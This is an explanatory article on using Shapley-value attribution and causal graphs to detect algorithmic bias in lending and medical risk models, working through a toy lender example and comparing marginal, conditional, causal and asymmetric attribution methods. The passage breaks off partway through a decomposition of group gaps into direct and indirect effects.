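# Causal attribution as a monitor for algorithmic bias

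## What it means for a model to learn the wrong association

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats groups of people, measured against some standard of how it should treat them. Many of these systems are statistical models. To build one, a developer takes records of past cases, picks an outcome to predict (the label, or target), and fits a function that predicts that outcome from the other recorded facts about a case. Banks use such models to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care. The fitting procedure keeps whatever pattern improves prediction on the past records, whether the pattern reflects a person's finances or the street where they live.

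Attribution methods help identify which patterns a fitted model uses by scoring how much each input, region or internal part contributed to an output. The best-known score, the Shapley value, averages an input's added contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed. A bank can use such scores as a rough monitor by computing them for its decisions and tracking them over time. If the score for postcode rises, someone can ask why. The usefulness of the answer depends on what kind of mistake the bank is looking for.

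### Three faults

The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as race or sex, which are called protected attributes. A model may use a protected attribute, or it may use a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. It may also use a cue that has no meaningful connection to the task. If such a cue is linked to the label in the training data, the link is a spurious association, and a spurious association that the trained model uses is a shortcut. Suppose a bank's old files came from two branches, and the branch with the safer customers happened to scan its forms in colour. A model that scores colour scans higher is using a shortcut. The shortcut need not involve race or sex, and the model will fail once the other branch starts scanning in colour.

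The categories overlap, and a proxy is not always a mistake. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, repeats two examples that the European Commission gave for motor insurance. Men on average drive cars with bigger engines, so engine size is correlated with sex, but it is also directly relevant to risk, and insurers may price on it. Men are also taller than women on average, but height has no objective connection with accidents, so pricing on height is an indirect way of pricing on sex. Both inputs are proxies for sex, and telling them apart requires knowledge about driving that inspecting the model cannot provide.

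Using a protected attribute can help the group one would expect it to harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares medical risk scores with and without race, in a setting where family history was under-reported more for some racial groups than for others. Black participants made up 74.4% of the top half of predicted risk when the score used race and 66.1% when it did not. The race-blind score underpredicted Black participants' risk, and the score with race was better calibrated, meaning that its predictions matched actual risk more closely. A monitor that flagged any non-zero attribution to race would have flagged the better-calibrated model.

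### A lender with two inputs

A toy case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A lender records each applicant's group, A, which is 0 or 1, with half the applicants in each. It also records a postcode indicator, P, which is 0 or 1 and equals A for 90% of the applicants within each group. The lending score is

S = 0.6 × P

and A has weight zero. In group 1, 90% of applicants score 0.6 and the rest score nothing, so the average is 0.54. In group 0 the average is 0.06. The group gap, the difference in average output between the groups, is 0.48, and it comes from a model that makes no use of A at all.

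### Measuring the gap

The usual fairness metrics compare decisions between groups. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision and Y = 1 for a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in both groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

If the toy lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, and fails badly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had two complaints about demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. And where repayment rates really differ between groups, even a perfect predictor of repayment violates it. They proposed equalized odds, which compares only people with the same actual outcome:

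Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group, and that the same hold for people who would default. A perfect predictor always satisfies this, because the criterion compares predictions only with the recorded outcome, Y. It therefore misses any unfairness in Y itself. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of employers who discriminate against disabled people. The discrimination makes it harder for these people to repay their loans, so the unfairness is already in Y.

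Failing either test does not by itself establish discrimination. Chhun and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A disparity is any systematic difference between groups. It becomes a bias when it departs from a stated standard, for instance when the model makes more errors for one group, and discrimination when the context and the law make that bias unacceptable. Demographic parity measures a disparity, so someone still has to supply the standard for bias and judge whether the bias is unacceptable.

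The metrics also do not identify the cause. If the toy lender's formula were instead 0.06 + 0.48 × A, which uses group membership directly and ignores postcode, the group averages would still be 0.06 and 0.54. An auditor who had only the averages could not tell which formula the lender used.

Hardt and colleagues construct two situations to prove that more detailed statistics need not settle the question. In the first, an applicant's financial record depends on group only through whether the applicant repays, and the score adds group membership (coded −1 or 1) to that record because doing so improves prediction. This looks like profiling. In the second, the score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups, and repayment depends on wealth alone. In the first situation, the scores of members of group a cluster around a + 1 if they repay and a − 1 if they default. Hardt and colleagues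 give wealth exactly that distribution in the second situation and choose the repayment probabilities to match. Outcome, group and score then have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no test on those three quantities can distinguish them, however large the sample.

Both scores fail equalized odds, and subtracting group membership corrects both. For the profiling lender, this undoes the profiling, but it makes the other lender treat two equally wealthy applicants differently because of their group. Even a table of all the features would not help an auditor who did not know what the columns meant.

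### Causal graphs and the do-operator

What the auditor lacks is an account of how the numbers came about. A causal graph is a way of writing one down. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly influence the second. The arrows commit the analyst to little, since the influence may turn out to be zero. The missing arrows are the real assumptions, because each one rules a direct influence out. The toy lender's graph is

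A → P → S

In words: group membership influences where people live, where people live determines the score, and no arrow runs straight from A to S.

The do-operator, written do(A = 1), stands for an intervention that sets A to 1 for everyone, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it, and lets everything downstream follow. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, define this by treating the graph as a set of equations, one per variable, and replacing the equation for A with the constant. Conditioning on A = 1, by contrast, only selects the people who already belong to group 1. In the graph above, both operations give the same average scores. The average is 0.54 under do(A = 1) and 0.06 under do(A = 0), so the whole gap of 0.48 is an effect of A.

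Now suppose that A does not influence P, and that both have a common cause, such as where an applicant's grandparents settled. The data can look exactly the same, with the same 90% agreement and the same gap. But setting A by intervention now does not change postcodes, so the average score is 0.30 under either setting and A has no effect on it. The running example assumes that A influences P, but whether this holds for real lenders is an open question. Plečko and Bareinboim's template for fairness problems lists zip code as an example of a variable that the protected attribute does not influence. Kusner and Loftus point out that many causal models could have produced a given data set, so a modeller needs experiments and expert knowledge to choose among them.

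A causal graph lets one ask which paths produce a gap. In the University of California, Berkeley admissions data that Plečko and Bareinboim use, men were 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted than women. In their simplified model, being male raises the chance of applying to a science department by λ, applying to a science department raises the chance of admission by β, and being male raises the chance of admission directly by α. The gap is α + λβ. The values α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7 fit the data, and with them all 14 points come through department choice. A university that raised men's chance of admission directly by 14 percentage points, with department choice playing no part, would show the same gap.

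### Deleting the attribute

The oldest remedy for biased models is to withhold the protected attribute, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. Chhun and colleagues call it largely obsolete because modern data sets contain so many correlated variables that a model can reconstruct the withheld attribute. They mention that postcode, type of telephone and spending habits can correlate strongly with ethnic origin.

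The toy lender shows how the reconstruction happens. Suppose past loan officers gave members of group 1 a score of 0.75 and members of group 0 a score of zero, and the bank trains a model on those scores after deleting A. Among applicants with P = 1, 90% belong to group 1, so their average past score is 0.675. Among applicants with P = 0, it is 0.075. The best prediction from postcode alone therefore gives P a weight of 0.6, which matches the lender's formula apart from a constant. Deleting A reduces the gap between the groups from 0.75 to 0.48, but also removes the one input that would have made the cause obvious.

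The pattern is much the same in real lending data. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) fitted several models, all without sensitive attributes, to 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. Alcarva reports the disparate-impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other group's. A ratio of 1 means parity, and US employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio was 0.67 for a logistic regression, a simple and readable model. A neural network ranked applicants by risk more accurately, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but its disparate-impact ratio was worse, at 0.58.

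The logistic regression also had an equal-opportunity difference of −0.165. This measure compares approval rates only among people with the good outcome, so the disadvantage of about 16 points persisted among good-risk applicants. These figures are strong evidence that leaving out the attribute does not remove the gap. However, they do not identify the inputs responsible for it or separate the proxies that are relevant to repayment from those that are not, as we would want attribution to do.

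### When the target is wrong

The faults described so far lie in the model's inputs, but the best-documented case of racial bias in a deployed medical algorithm had a different origin. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that a widely used commercial model had produced for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. US health systems used the model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

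Patients with the same score were not equally sick: at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Race was not among the model's inputs, and the model did its assigned job well. The developers had trained it to predict medical costs, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score). But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated how sick Black patients were.

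To gauge the damage, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated closing the health gap at the programme's cut-off. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes that rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which is not quite right, because the simulation did not change the model's target. Obermeyer and colleagues tested new targets separately by training fresh models on the hospital's data, and found a smaller but still large effect. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model of total cost and 26.7% for a model of chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias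 in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A revised target that combined health with cost then removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the original model as "competently predicting the wrong thing", a fault that attribution is liable to miss. Attribution scores divide a model's output among its inputs. For this model, those were past costs, diagnoses, medications and other insurance-claims data. Race would receive no score, and the attribution could still be entirely correct. A good model of future spending should rely heavily on past spending. A reviewer who saw "past costs" at the top of the list might wonder whether spending is a fair measure of sickness, but that doubt would come from the reviewer's knowledge of American health care. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the model's risk scores with diagnoses,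 blood pressure readings and laboratory results, measures of health that the developers had not set the model to predict.

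## Dividing one prediction among its inputs

An attribution can help a bank see which inputs its model relies on, but not whether the model predicts the right thing. In the toy lender, an applicant with A = 1 and P = 1 scores 0.60 and the average applicant scores 0.30, so an attribution has to divide the difference of 0.30 between A and P. The amount assigned to A is 0, 0.12 or 0.24 depending on which published method from the Shapley family is used, even though the formula S = 0.6 × P does not use A and it seems obvious that P should get everything.

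### Changing one input at a time

The simplest way to find out whether a model uses an input is to change the input and watch the output. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) builds a family of measures on this idea. Its running example is a moving company that uses a classifier to make hiring decisions. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and they are correlated with each other and with being hired. It matters legally which one the classifier uses, because the company could defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

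An analyst sees that the classifier approves 20% of women. The analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the approval rate stays where it was. Doing the same to lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%, so lifting ability has more influence on women's approval than gender does. In general, one picks a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women approved, and computes

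influence of input i = Q(real data) − Q(data with random draws in place of input i)

The draws come from the input's distribution in the population and do not depend on anything else about the person, which breaks the correlation between that input and the others.

Datta and colleagues trained income classifiers on US census data with and without gender as an input. For a logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 with gender and 0.215 without it, so an auditor with only the correlation would hardly have noticed the difference. The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to exactly zero when gender was removed. In another experiment, they assigned people to postcodes at random and gave everyone in the protected group a negative outcome in a chosen fraction of the postcodes. The influence of gender rose almost in proportion to that fraction, as one would want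 from a monitor.

The same measure works for individuals. A classifier trained to predict arrests flagged a man, "Mr. Z", who had no history of drug use or smoking. His race, birth year and gender were the most influential inputs.

Men and women can fare differently even when gender receives an attribution of zero, because other inputs can produce the difference. When Datta and colleagues measured how much each input influenced the gap between the sexes, marital status had more influence than sex did.

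Changing one input at a time also misses inputs that work together. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing only age or only income does nothing, but changing both reverses the decision. This is common in practice. For more than half of the 19,537 people Datta and colleagues examined, no single input influenced the outcome. One therefore has to change inputs in groups and then divide each group's joint effect among its members, which Datta and colleagues did with the Shapley value.

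### Averaging over orders

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of a group of cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs. If T is a set of inputs whose values we know, the value function v(T) is the output we then expect from the model. For our applicant, v(∅) = 0.30 and v({A, P}) = 0.60 are beyond dispute, because the first is the average, which we should expect when we know none of the inputs, and the second is the actual score.

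Now reveal the inputs one at a time. If A comes first, it contributes v({A}) − v(∅), and P then contributes v({A, P}) − v({A}). The middle term cancels when we add the two, so the total is 0.30 whatever v({A}) may be. But revealing P first can produce different shares, and nothing about the model favours either order. The Shapley value averages them:

φ_A = ½ [v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({A, P}) − v({P})]

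φ_P = ½ [v({P}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({A, P}) − v({A})]

With n inputs there are n! orders. In |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! of them, the inputs that come before input i are exactly those in T, since the inputs before i can come in any order and so can those after it. This gives the general formula:

φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i.

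Averaging over orders is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, usually called axioms. Efficiency requires that the shares add up to the prediction's difference from the average. The dummy axiom requires that an input that never changes v get a share of zero. Symmetry requires that two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal shares. Additivity requires that if we add two value functions, each input's share for the sum is the sum of its shares for the two functions.

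The proof is short for two inputs. Let a be what A contributes alone, v({A}) − v(∅), and let p be what P contributes alone. Let c be the remainder, so that a + p + c equals the total. Then v, measured from v(∅), is the sum of three value functions: one that equals a whenever we know A, one that equals p whenever we know P, and one that equals c only when we know both. Each is zero otherwise. In the first, P is a dummy, so A must get all of a. In the second, A is a dummy, so P must get all of p. In the third, A and P are interchangeable, so each must get c/2. By additivity, A gets a + c/2 in total and P gets p + c/2, which are the averages above.

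The axioms determine how to divide v, but not which v to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several methods that differ in this choice, and concludes that the differences make the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a bit strong, because the axioms still allow only one division once someone has chosen v. But citing them doesn't justify a particular attribution score, since the score also depends on that choice.

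### When an input is unknown

A model needs a value for every input, so "the output when we know only A" has no meaning until we decide what to use for P. The usual method is to draw values of P from a dataset, called the reference data, and average the model's outputs. It is difficult to decide whether those draws should depend on the known value of A.

For the toy lender, v({P}) is 0.60 in every version because the score depends only on P. The versions therefore differ only in v({A}), the score we expect for someone in group 1 whose postcode we do not know.

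The marginal version, also called interventional, draws the missing postcode from all applicants and ignores A. Half of them have P = 1, so v({A}) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and

φ_A = ½ (0.30 − 0.30) + ½ (0.60 − 0.60) = 0

φ_P = ½ (0.60 − 0.30) + ½ (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.30

The conditional version draws the postcode only from applicants who share the known value, A = 1. Of these, 90% have P = 1, so v({A}) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and

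φ_A = ½ (0.54 − 0.30) + ½ (0.60 − 0.60) = 0.12

φ_P = ½ (0.60 − 0.30) + ½ (0.60 − 0.54) = 0.18

The two-input proof shows where the 0.12 comes from. In the conditional version, a is 0.24 and p is 0.30. Their sum is more than the 0.30 available, so c is −0.24. This negative remainder is an overlap, because the postcode reveals everything about the score that group membership does. Symmetry splits the overlap equally between the two inputs, which leaves A with 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12.

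Confusion between the two versions dates back at least to SHAP, the method and software package that made Shapley scores popular, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, point out that Lundberg and Lee defined v as a conditional average, but that their suggested estimation procedure computes the marginal one. Almost all other packages also compute only marginal scores, so a bank that runs standard software on the toy lender will most likely get a score of zero for A.

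### The dispute over dropped inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the SHAP software computes the right quantity, rather than the conditional version described in its stated theory. They take two binary inputs that are always equal and a model that outputs the first and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is ½ above average, and the conditional version attributes ¼ to the ignored input. The dummy axiom does not prevent this because it applies to v, not to the model, and under the conditional v, learning the ignored input changes the expected output.

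Their main argument is causal. They separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the model, and only the entered numbers cause the output. Suppose we intervene on one of those numbers. The others stay as they were, however closely the underlying characteristics are connected in life, so we should draw them from the reference data without conditioning:

E[output | do(inputs in T = their values)] = average output with the other inputs drawn from their ordinary joint distribution

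The right-hand side is the marginal v. Computing it doesn't require knowing how people's characteristics influence one another. Janzing and colleagues note that Datta and colleagues already had all these ideas, at least implicitly.

This argument is more convincing than the accompanying experiments. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models, defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and showed that marginal scores came closer to this than conditional scores did. But the marginal formula yields exactly that product for a linear model, so the experiments were almost certain to favor marginal scores.

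Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional scores can mislead fairness reviews. Even if a model doesn't use a forbidden feature, that feature can have a large conditional score, and a reviewer would wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, the other seven also had non-zero conditional scores.

The marginal version, however, evaluates the model on people who could not exist. In census data, it may combine "never married" with "husband". The model was not trained on any such people, so its output for them may be almost arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, reports that Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland for this reason favoured the conditional version for risk management. The problem is harmless for the toy lender because its formula behaves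 the same everywhere, even though half the postcodes drawn for group 1 are P = 0 when only 10% should be. A neural network may behave differently on such unrealistic combinations than on the data it was trained on.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024), written at the US lender Capital One, raises a different objection to the conditional version. With two inputs, each conditional score is the average of two results that rest on incompatible causal assumptions. If A influences P and we reveal A first, A gets 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24. If P influences A and we reveal P first, A gets 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. The average is 0.12. Rozenfeld considers the conditional version unsound because it treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once, but sees impossible combinations as a practical problem that can be at least partly fixed.

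This objection holds against anyone who reads the 0.12 as an effect of group membership, but is weaker against someone who only wants to know how informative group membership is about the score. Rozenfeld mentions a compromise from earlier work, which calls marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data". If the bank wants to know whether its model uses A, the marginal score of zero is the right answer.

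### Effects that run through other inputs

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept that the marginal version describes the algorithm correctly, but they want an explanation that includes the world the data came from. By construction, a marginal score contains only the direct effect of an input. If A determines where people live and postcode determines the score, A receives nothing, although changing A would change the score. Heskes and colleagues therefore drop the separation between characteristics and entered numbers, and define

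v(T) = E[output | do(characteristics in T = their values)]

so that the remaining inputs respond to the intervention as they would in life.

For the toy lender, the attributions now depend on the causal graph, even when the model and data are the same. If A influences P, setting A = 1 results in P = 1 for 90% of people, so v({A}) = 0.54. A then gets 0.12 and P gets 0.18, as in the conditional version. If A and P only share a common cause, setting A = 1 doesn't change postcodes, so v({A}) = 0.30. A then gets 0 and P gets 0.30, as in the marginal version.

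Heskes and colleagues also split each input's contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in expected output when the input takes its value and the distribution of the unknown inputs stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. Where A influences P, A's direct effect is zero in either order. Its indirect effect is 0.24 when A comes first and zero when P comes first, so A's average credit is 0.12, all of it indirect.

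A model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. illustrates the difference. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. The marginal version gives nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and the causal version, which accounts for season's influence on temperature, explains the two predictions differently.

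Whether that is an improvement depends on what one wants to explain. Heskes and colleagues appeal to psychological theories of how people assign causes, but say that user studies should confirm whether their scores meet practitioners' needs. The scores are easier to justify when the concern is discrimination, because an attribute that affects the prediction through postcode may matter as much to the applicant as one the formula uses directly.

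### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already found another way to use causal knowledge. They keep the conditional v but give up the symmetry axiom, so that the orders no longer need equal weight. If A is a known cause of P, they count only the order in which A comes first:

φ_A = 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24

φ_P = 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06

The shares still add up to 0.30. A now gets the whole overlap, and P gets only what it adds once we know A.

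The choice can change the scores considerably. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and averaged each input's score over many people. Sex scored relatively low in the ordinary version. When they placed age, sex, native country and race before the other inputs, sex scored highest of all, because sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours.

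The opposite order is also useful, for example if a university decides that department choice is a legitimate reason for men and women to have different admission rates. Revealing department before gender gives gender credit only for the influence that department does not account for. Frye and colleagues tried this on two synthetic data sets. In the first, men's and women's admission rates (62% and 38%) differed only because of department choice, and the score for gender vanished. In the second, unrecorded referrals also favoured men, and gender kept a non-zero score. A model that fit the first data set exactly would ignore gender, so a marginal score should have led to much the same conclusion.

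If the bank accepts postcode as a legitimate reason in this sense, revealing P first gives A a score of 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. The same model, data and value function can thus give A a score of 0.24 or 0, depending on which reasons the bank accepts.

Without symmetry, the scores are sensitive to the causal order the analyst assumes. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets ¼. If an analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, even though neither influences the other, the scores change to 0 and ½. The asymmetric version also conditions on A instead of intervening on it, so an analyst who wrongly puts A first when the two inputs only share a common cause will credit A with 0.24 for an effect that does not exist. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal knowledge would negate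 the benefits of their method, and ask users to have a domain expert verify that knowledge.

For the applicant with A = 1 and P = 1, the versions compare as follows.

| Version | Expected score given only A = 1 | Share of A | Share of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Causal, if A influences P | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Causal, if A and P only share a common cause | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
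| Asymmetric, A first | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

### Two kinds of intervention

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "intervention" for two different acts. The first is changing a number on the application form and running the model again. Anyone with access to the model can do this, and it shows how the model computes its score. The second is changing the characteristic itself and letting the consequences follow, which for most protected attributes can only be imagined. The result of this second intervention depends on how people come to live where they do. The model contains no information about that, so the analyst has to supply it as a causal graph.

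In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) worked out when the effect of changing a model's input can be interpreted as a causal effect in the world. They consider the average change in a model's prediction when one input goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. In general, this measures only association. A model trained on ice cream sales and drownings will predict more drownings when the sales figure rises, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

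The change identifies the direct causes of the outcome under strict conditions. The data must include every relevant variable, and their statistical dependencies must match the causal graph. The model must have learned the true probabilities exactly, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. If some direct causes are missing, an input may show an effect because it is a proxy for one of them.

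The bank that deleted A is in that position. Its past loan officers had scored applicants by group, and the new model learned to use postcode as a substitute. Changing P on the form raises the model's score by 0.6, but it would be wrong to infer that the loan officers had cared about postcodes. The marginal version gives P the full 0.30 and does not by itself show that the model is using P in place of A.

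Marginal scores are a sensible default for a monitor because they need no causal graph and measure how the deployed model's output depends on each input. But a zero for a protected attribute shows only that the model's formula does not use it directly. To claim more, the bank has to choose a causal graph and justify it.

### Causal scores since 2025

Recent work has made causal scores easier to compute. A software package by Jullum and colleagues now offers conditional, asymmetric and causal scores. For causal scores, the user must put the inputs in at least a rough causal order and state where there may be hidden common causes.

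With d variables there are 2^d possible sets to intervene on, but a causal graph can make many of them redundant. In the toy graph A → P → S, setting both A and P has the same effect on S as setting P alone, because A affects S only through P. The algorithm in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) finds all such groups of equivalent interventions and evaluates each group once. The number of groups ranges from about d to 2^d, depending on the graph.

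When some common causes are unobserved, the data may not determine the effect of an intervention, and a single undetermined effect can make the whole calculation impossible. Witter and colleagues prove that if the data and graph determine the effects of the d interventions on single variables, they also determine the effects of all the others. A bank can therefore check early on whether its graph supports causal scores, although the check assumes that the graph is correct.

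Witter and colleagues treat "do-Shapley" and "causal Shapley" as two names for one quantity. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes a distinction that matters for an audit, because do-Shapley values divide the real outcome, such as repayment, while the causal values of Heskes and colleagues divide the model's output. The two can disagree about a suppressor, an input that is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model correct another input. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from blood sugar and whether the patient has just eaten. A recent meal doesn't affect whether the patient has diabetes, but it raises blood sugar, so a good model predicts a lower risk for the same reading if the patient has just eaten.

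*cc-Shapley* gives an example in which causal Shapley values assign a suppressor a negative score, and calls that score false. The score misdescribes how the suppressor relates to the outcome, but it fairly describes the model, which does use the suppressor. An auditor would want to know both how the suppressor relates to the outcome and how the model uses it.

Intervening also changes how much credit goes to consequences of the predicted variable. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains a prediction of M from X and Y, where X causes M and M causes Y. Observing Y makes a high X more likely, so ordinary SHAP gives Y some of X's credit. Setting Y by intervention doesn't affect X, and Y's share falls from about 0.19 to 0.125.

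*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) argues that existing causal methods mostly intervene on whole variables and so cannot capture what individual arrows in the graph contribute. If group membership affected a loan score through both income and postcode, a single attribution for group membership would combine the effects of both routes, even though a bank might regard one as acceptable and the other not.

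The causal graph must still be obtained separately. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn it from the data with the PC algorithm, which tests which variables remain correlated when others are held fixed. It then weights each input's score by that input's estimated causal effect. With many variables, these tests can sometimes establish the direction of an arrow in the graph. But the toy lender's records contain only A and P, which would be correlated whether A influences P, P influences A, or both share a hidden cause. The algorithm would have no basis for choosing a direction, so the causal score for A could be 0.12 or 0.

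## Dividing a gap between groups among features and causal paths

An attribution score explains one prediction, but a bank that suspects bias usually starts with a gap between two groups. In 2020 Scott Lundberg, the co-creator of SHAP, proposed a simple way to get from one to the other, which SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* describes. The bank computes scores for everyone, averages each input's scores within each group, and subtracts. A person's scores add up to that person's prediction minus the overall average, so the differences add up to the gap:

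gap = Σ_i [ average of φ_i in group 1 − average of φ_i in group 0 ]

For the toy lender with S = 0.6 × P, the marginal score of postcode is 0.30 for every applicant with P = 1 and −0.30 for everyone else. It averages 0.24 in group 1 and −0.24 in group 0, so postcode accounts for the whole gap of 0.48 and A for none of it. (Conditional scores would split the gap equally between the two.)

Now suppose the lender wants to close the gap and changes its formula to

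S = 0.6 × P − 0.48 × A

Both groups now average 0.06, so the gap is gone. But A, which used to score zero, now has a marginal score of −0.24 for a person with A = 1 and 0.24 for a person with A = 0. In Lundberg's sum, A contributes −0.48 and postcode 0.48. A monitor that checked only the score for A would pass the lender with the large gap and flag the one with no gap. The size of the protected attribute's score therefore does not show whether outcomes are equal. The flag does reflect a difference in treatment, because the new formula scores two applicants from the same postcode 0.48 apart if they belong to different groups.

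### Treating groups as players

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, use the Shapley value twice, first to measure the gap and then to explain it. In the first stage the players are the groups themselves. Take a rate of interest, such as the share of real high earners that a classifier identifies. Let v(men) be this rate among men divided by the rate a random classifier would achieve, and define v(women) and v(both) in the same way. With two players, the Shapley values are

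φ_men = ½ [v(both) + v(men) − v(women)]

φ_women = ½ [v(both) + v(women) − v(men)]

and their difference is v(men) − v(women). The first stage thus restates the ordinary gap on a new scale. Its significance test is, as Amri-Jouidel and colleagues note, a standard test for comparing two proportions.

The second stage is more useful. It recomputes each group's Shapley value with only some of the features available, then uses the results to calculate a Shapley value for each feature. A feature's share of the gap is its contribution for men minus its contribution for women. A second test checks whether that share differs from zero by dividing it by its standard error, which allows for possible correlation between the two contributions because they come from the same data.

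Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried this on census records of 48,842 people, combining five classifiers to predict who earned more than $50,000. The difference between men and women was 0.482 (95% interval 0.407 to 0.557). The random baseline was 0.5, so the real gap is half of 0.482, or about 24 percentage points. Together with the published counts of high earners, this implies that the model identified about 84% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women.

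Age contributed 0.430 to the gap of 0.482, and weekly hours contributed 0.281. Education contributed 0.067, which was not statistically significant. Marital status contributed −0.296, so it narrowed the gap. Earlier studies, including one by Datta and colleagues, had identified marital status as a source of the gap between the sexes. The findings may differ because the studies used different metrics, since an input can widen the gap in favourable predictions while helping the model identify women who do have high earnings.

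The sizes of these contributions are less certain than their intervals suggest. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other rules for dividing a total among players, and counted a feature as a driver if it was significant under at least three of the five rules. Age, hours and marital status all passed, which supports the claim that age matters. But four of the five rules produce the same total, 0.482, and among those four, age's contribution ranged from 0.409 to 0.817.

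They then applied a standard correction for equalized odds. The difference fell to 0.047, and neither it nor the features' contributions were still significant. Based on the published values, the share of high earners the model correctly identified rose from about 60% to 66% among women and fell from about 84% to 69% among men. The correction narrowed the gap mostly by making the model worse for men, which would not be visible from the feature contributions alone.

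Large contributions can also cancel to give a gap of zero, as the toy lender's 0.48 and −0.48 do. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues prove that the contributions are guaranteed to be equal across groups only if the classifier is fair on every subset of its features, a much stricter condition than fairness on the full set.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Dividing a gap among features leaves open how the groups came to differ on those features. For that one needs a causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim sort the variables into the protected attribute A, the outcome Y, mediators M that A may influence, and confounders C that A does not influence but that may be related to both A and Y. Write Y(1, M(0)) for the outcome a person would have if A were 1 but the mediators kept the values they would have had under A = 0. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, the gap splits into

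direct = E[Y(1, M(0)) | A = 0] − E[Y(0, M(0)) | A = 0]

indirect = E[Y(1, M(1)) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, M(0)) | A = 0]

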